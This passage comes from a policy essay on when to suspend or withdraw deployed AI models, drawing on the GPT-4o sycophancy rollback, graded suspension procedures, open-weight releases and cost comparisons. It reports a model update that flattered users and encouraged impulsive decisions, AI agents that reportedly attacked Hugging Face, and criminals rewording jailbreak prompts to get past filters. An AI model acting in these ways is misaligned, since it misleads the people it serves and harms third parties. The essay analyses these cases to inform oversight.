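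In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after it had finished rolling the update out to users on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

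Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users had liked it. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The problem was plain after two days of general use. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

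The bar for removing the GPT‑4o update was rightly low. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harmful change of tone could reach a great many of them. Users lost very little when the update was removed, because they relied on ChatGPT rather than on an update that was a few days old, and the older version was ready to replace it.

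The episode also supports giving more weight to evidence from use than to evidence from a laboratory. OpenAI admitted that it was wrong to launch, and now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. However, a period of use without incident is weaker evidence about rare attacks than it seems. If the chance of an attack is 0.001 a day, a year will pass without one about 69% of the time (0.999³⁶⁵). A first year without an attack therefore shows little more than that the model does not cause disasters daily.

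A higher bar for removal gives developers an incentive to launch early, sign up as many customers as possible and then argue that too many people depend on the model for anyone to switch it off. Officials can weaken that incentive by making developers prepare substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts with customers in safety-critical work require a backup plan, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A suspension does less harm when customers have a working backup. A developer that conceals a known flaw while customers come to depend on its model should not be able to use their dependence in its defence.

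### A graded procedure

Proposals for staged responses are older than the Fable 5 dispute. Under the 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues, developers would decide in advance which findings trigger which measures. In their example, which concerns a model that makes biological weapons easier to design, the trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires much the same abilities. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to approved safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the problem. Accepting a harmless organism as evidence is sensible, since nobody has to make a dangerous one to show that the model can help design it. A 2024 paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, placed these measures in a wider set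 of overlapping defences and stressed that they depend on thresholds and continuous monitoring.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) address a problem that no single developer can solve. Under their scheme, when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are told so that they can pause related work too. Each resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe versions ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to legally required ones, and they warn that agreements between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law.

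In 2026 developers adopted parts of these ideas. Anthropic said in June that it would begin deploying mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that criminals were using to cripple power grids or banks. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main reporting channels and said it would share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, but it did not say when it would suspend a model. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back larger training runs until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted the main run on 28 August. This suspension had conditions for ending it, but OpenAI set them itself, and the suspension applied to training rather than to a product.

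A fuller procedure for a product on sale could have five steps. The deadlines are suggestions, and a government would need to adjust them with experience:

1. **Triage within 24 hours.** The developer tries to reproduce the finding, searches its records for signs that anyone has used the technique, and gives the flaw a provisional severity score. It checks whether the finding contradicts its reasons for releasing the model, and warns other developers whose models may share the flaw.
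2. **Interim mitigation within three days.** The developer applies the narrowest measure that brings the risk under control, such as a filter, a cap on use or access for vetted customers only. For the most dangerous findings, it starts at once.
3. **An independent check within seven days.** A team with no stake in the developer or the person who reported the flaw reproduces the finding, attacks the mitigation and gives the same tasks to rival models.
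4. **Suspension for at most seven days.** If the remaining harm exceeds the benefit, an official orders a suspension and gives the developer written reasons. The order lapses unless a judge renews it on fresh evidence.
5. **Written conditions for return.** The order names the tests that the repaired model has to pass, who will run them and how soon they must report.

The last step needs the most care, because a condition that nobody can meet, such as "guardrails that nobody can bypass", turns a suspension into a withdrawal. A usable condition might be that an outside team cannot reproduce the attack or a close variant of it in 200 hours. The order could also cap the number of harmless requests that the new filter may block, so that the developer does not meet the condition by making the model useless to defenders.

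An official should be able to suspend a model immediately, without waiting for the first three steps, if criminals are already using a flaw or its first use could kill thousands of people. The independent check should then be done while the model is offline. Some responses are too urgent to wait for an official. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filter has to automatically stop an answer containing a pathogen design, since the damage is done once the user has read it. They compare this with nuclear power stations, where sensors can shut down a reactor faster than an operator could.

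Their paper also describes how companies paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments when a participant fell ill. The researchers reported the illness to the company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. If the company or the board was worried, the company paused the trial before anyone knew whether the product had caused the illness. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. People could accept a pause on weak evidence because it didn't commit anyone to ending the trial. The process could still be slow, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Lifting the suspension of a model sold worldwide could be slow for the same reason if every government insisted on its own conditions.

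### Why open weights move the decision to before release

Almost none of this procedure works once a model's weights have been published, because the developer can no longer filter or suspend other people's copies.

The expected harm from a flaw depends heavily on how long the flawed model stays in use. The milder flaw in the table has an expected harm of $100,000 a day. If the developer of a hosted model repairs it in 18 days, the total is $1.8 million. If copies of an open-weight model stay in use for three years, the total is about $110 million. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to compare harm and benefit over the model's whole useful life, including harm from flaws that nobody has discovered yet. It should also assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and so rely on tests of the model without them.

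The recent case of CyberStrikeAI, a toolset that uses AI to look for weaknesses in computer systems, shows how little a later withdrawal achieves. Its owner, the security company ThreatBook, took the open-source version offline on 26 November 2026 because attackers were using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that the project had gained more than 7,000 stars, which users give to show approval, on the code-sharing site GitHub. People looking for the free version were told to beware of copies appearing elsewhere. Three days before the withdrawal, a monitoring group had counted over 4,200 servers running tools of this type, about 6% of them linked to CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook's announcement didn't switch off any of those roughly 250 servers, some of which may well belong to legitimate testers. The company still sells a closed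 version to verified businesses and says it can revoke their access if they misuse it.

Some developers already set a higher bar for open models. When OpenAI delayed one, its research vice-president Aidan Clark said the company's bar for an open-source model was high, Samaa TV reports. He wanted a model the company could be proud of "along every axis", so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

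A strict rule before release can deprive users of open-weight models that they could run themselves. Nobody can cut off a hospital that runs its own copy of such a model, whether through a mistaken order or a dispute between a company and the government. The Fable 5 shutdown made that advantage more valuable, and any calculation of the benefits of release must include it.

### Three cases

The tests differ most clearly when officials apply them to the same flaws. The first case is Amazon's finding about Fable 5. The second is a hypothetical universal jailbreak that gives criminals abilities they could not get elsewhere. Gangs are already using it against hospitals, at a cost of $20 million a day, and the developer's best filter stops only 60% of the attacks because the gangs keep rewording their prompts. In the third case, also hypothetical, every leading hosted model has the same serious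 flaw and no developer has a working mitigation.

| Test | Amazon's finding | Jailbreak in criminal use | Flaw shared by every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flaw | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend all |
| Capability gain | Keep | Suspend | Keep all |
| Risk that mitigation cannot control | Keep, if Anthropic is right about the risk | Suspend | Suspend all |
| Imminent catastrophe | Keep | Depends on the expected scale | Depends on the expected scale |
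| Refuted assumption | Keep | Depends on what the developer claimed | Depends on what each developer claimed |
| Cost comparison | Keep, with a quick independent check | Suspend for the general public | Suspend all, if officials judge them together |

For Amazon's finding, the cost comparison depends on the government's worry that a small bypass might lead to the abilities of Mythos. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the extra harm was close to zero. Suppose instead there was a 5% chance that the officials were right, and that the harm would then have been $10 million a day. The expected harm would be $500,000 a day. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so the daily benefit was probably well above that. A high enough probability would change the answer, but a blind test of the technique on harder code could have settled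 much of the disagreement within days. On the public evidence, officials should have demanded that test and a mitigation, and left the model available in the meantime.

In the second case, the filter leaves $8 million of harm a day, against a benefit of $1 million. Suspension is clearly justified, even if the total damage never reaches the AEGIS thresholds. Anthropic's promise to begin mitigations at once would not be enough, since the developer has already done that and the attacks continue. Officials could try to keep access open for hospitals that use the model to defend themselves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a scenario in which a developer rejects this kind of exception because attackers could break into approved customers' accounts and continue from there. The exception makes sense only if those accounts are well protected.

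Comparing costs one model at a time can give the wrong answer when models share a flaw. Suppose attackers using the flaw do $30 million of damage a day across all the models. If officials suspend one model, most attackers switch to another, and the damage falls by only $500,000. The suspension costs that model's users $1 million, so it fails the test. The same is true of every other model, so all of them stay on sale. But suspending them all would prevent up to $30 million of damage a day. Users would also lose more because they would have no substitute, but even if they lost $12 million, a joint suspension would be worth it.

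Officials therefore have to consider models with the same flaw as a group, and Alaga and Schuett's scheme is most useful for this. A government order covering all the models would also avoid some of the antitrust risk that companies would face if they agreed among themselves to suspend them. The case for suspension is weaker if an open-weight model has the flaw too, because attackers can switch to it when the hosted models go offline.

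### Objections

The numbers in these examples are invented, and the real ones will be guesses. Two honest teams might disagree about the probability of an attack by a factor of a hundred, and a formula doesn't make either of them right. But to use it, they have to write down their assumptions, so a judge or a rival expert can see where they differ. An official who declares a flaw "a national security threat" has made the same guesses without showing them. When the estimates are too far apart to decide, and the harm could be catastrophic and a quick test is available, the best course is usually a short suspension. Otherwise, it is usually an interim mitigation.

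The developer also supplies much of the information, including how many people use the model and what its filter blocks, so it can exaggerate both the benefit and the success of the mitigation. The independent check reduces this problem only if the checkers can see the developer's records, and they currently have no general right to see them in the United States.

Another complaint is that the comparison favours large companies. An attacker needs only one account, so the expected harm from a dangerous model may be about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, while the benefit grows with the number of customers. A small developer would have its model suspended over a flaw that would not suspend a large developer's, and customers who knew this would prefer the large developer. This complaint has no complete answer, because a smaller benefit does justify less risk,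 but a government that applied the rule strictly would help to concentrate the industry. It could reduce the effect by giving small developers free access to testers, so that they could at least get their models back on the market as quickly as large ones do.

The most serious objection concerns fairness. Adding up dollars puts a programmer's saved hour and a hospital patient's safety into one total, although the patient may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Enough saved hours would always justify keeping the model online. Governments accept such trade-offs for cars and medicines, but the people who benefit from those products are usually also those at risk. When outsiders bear most of the danger, there is a good case for counting harm to them more heavily than lost convenience, and for refusing some risks of mass death however large the benefit.
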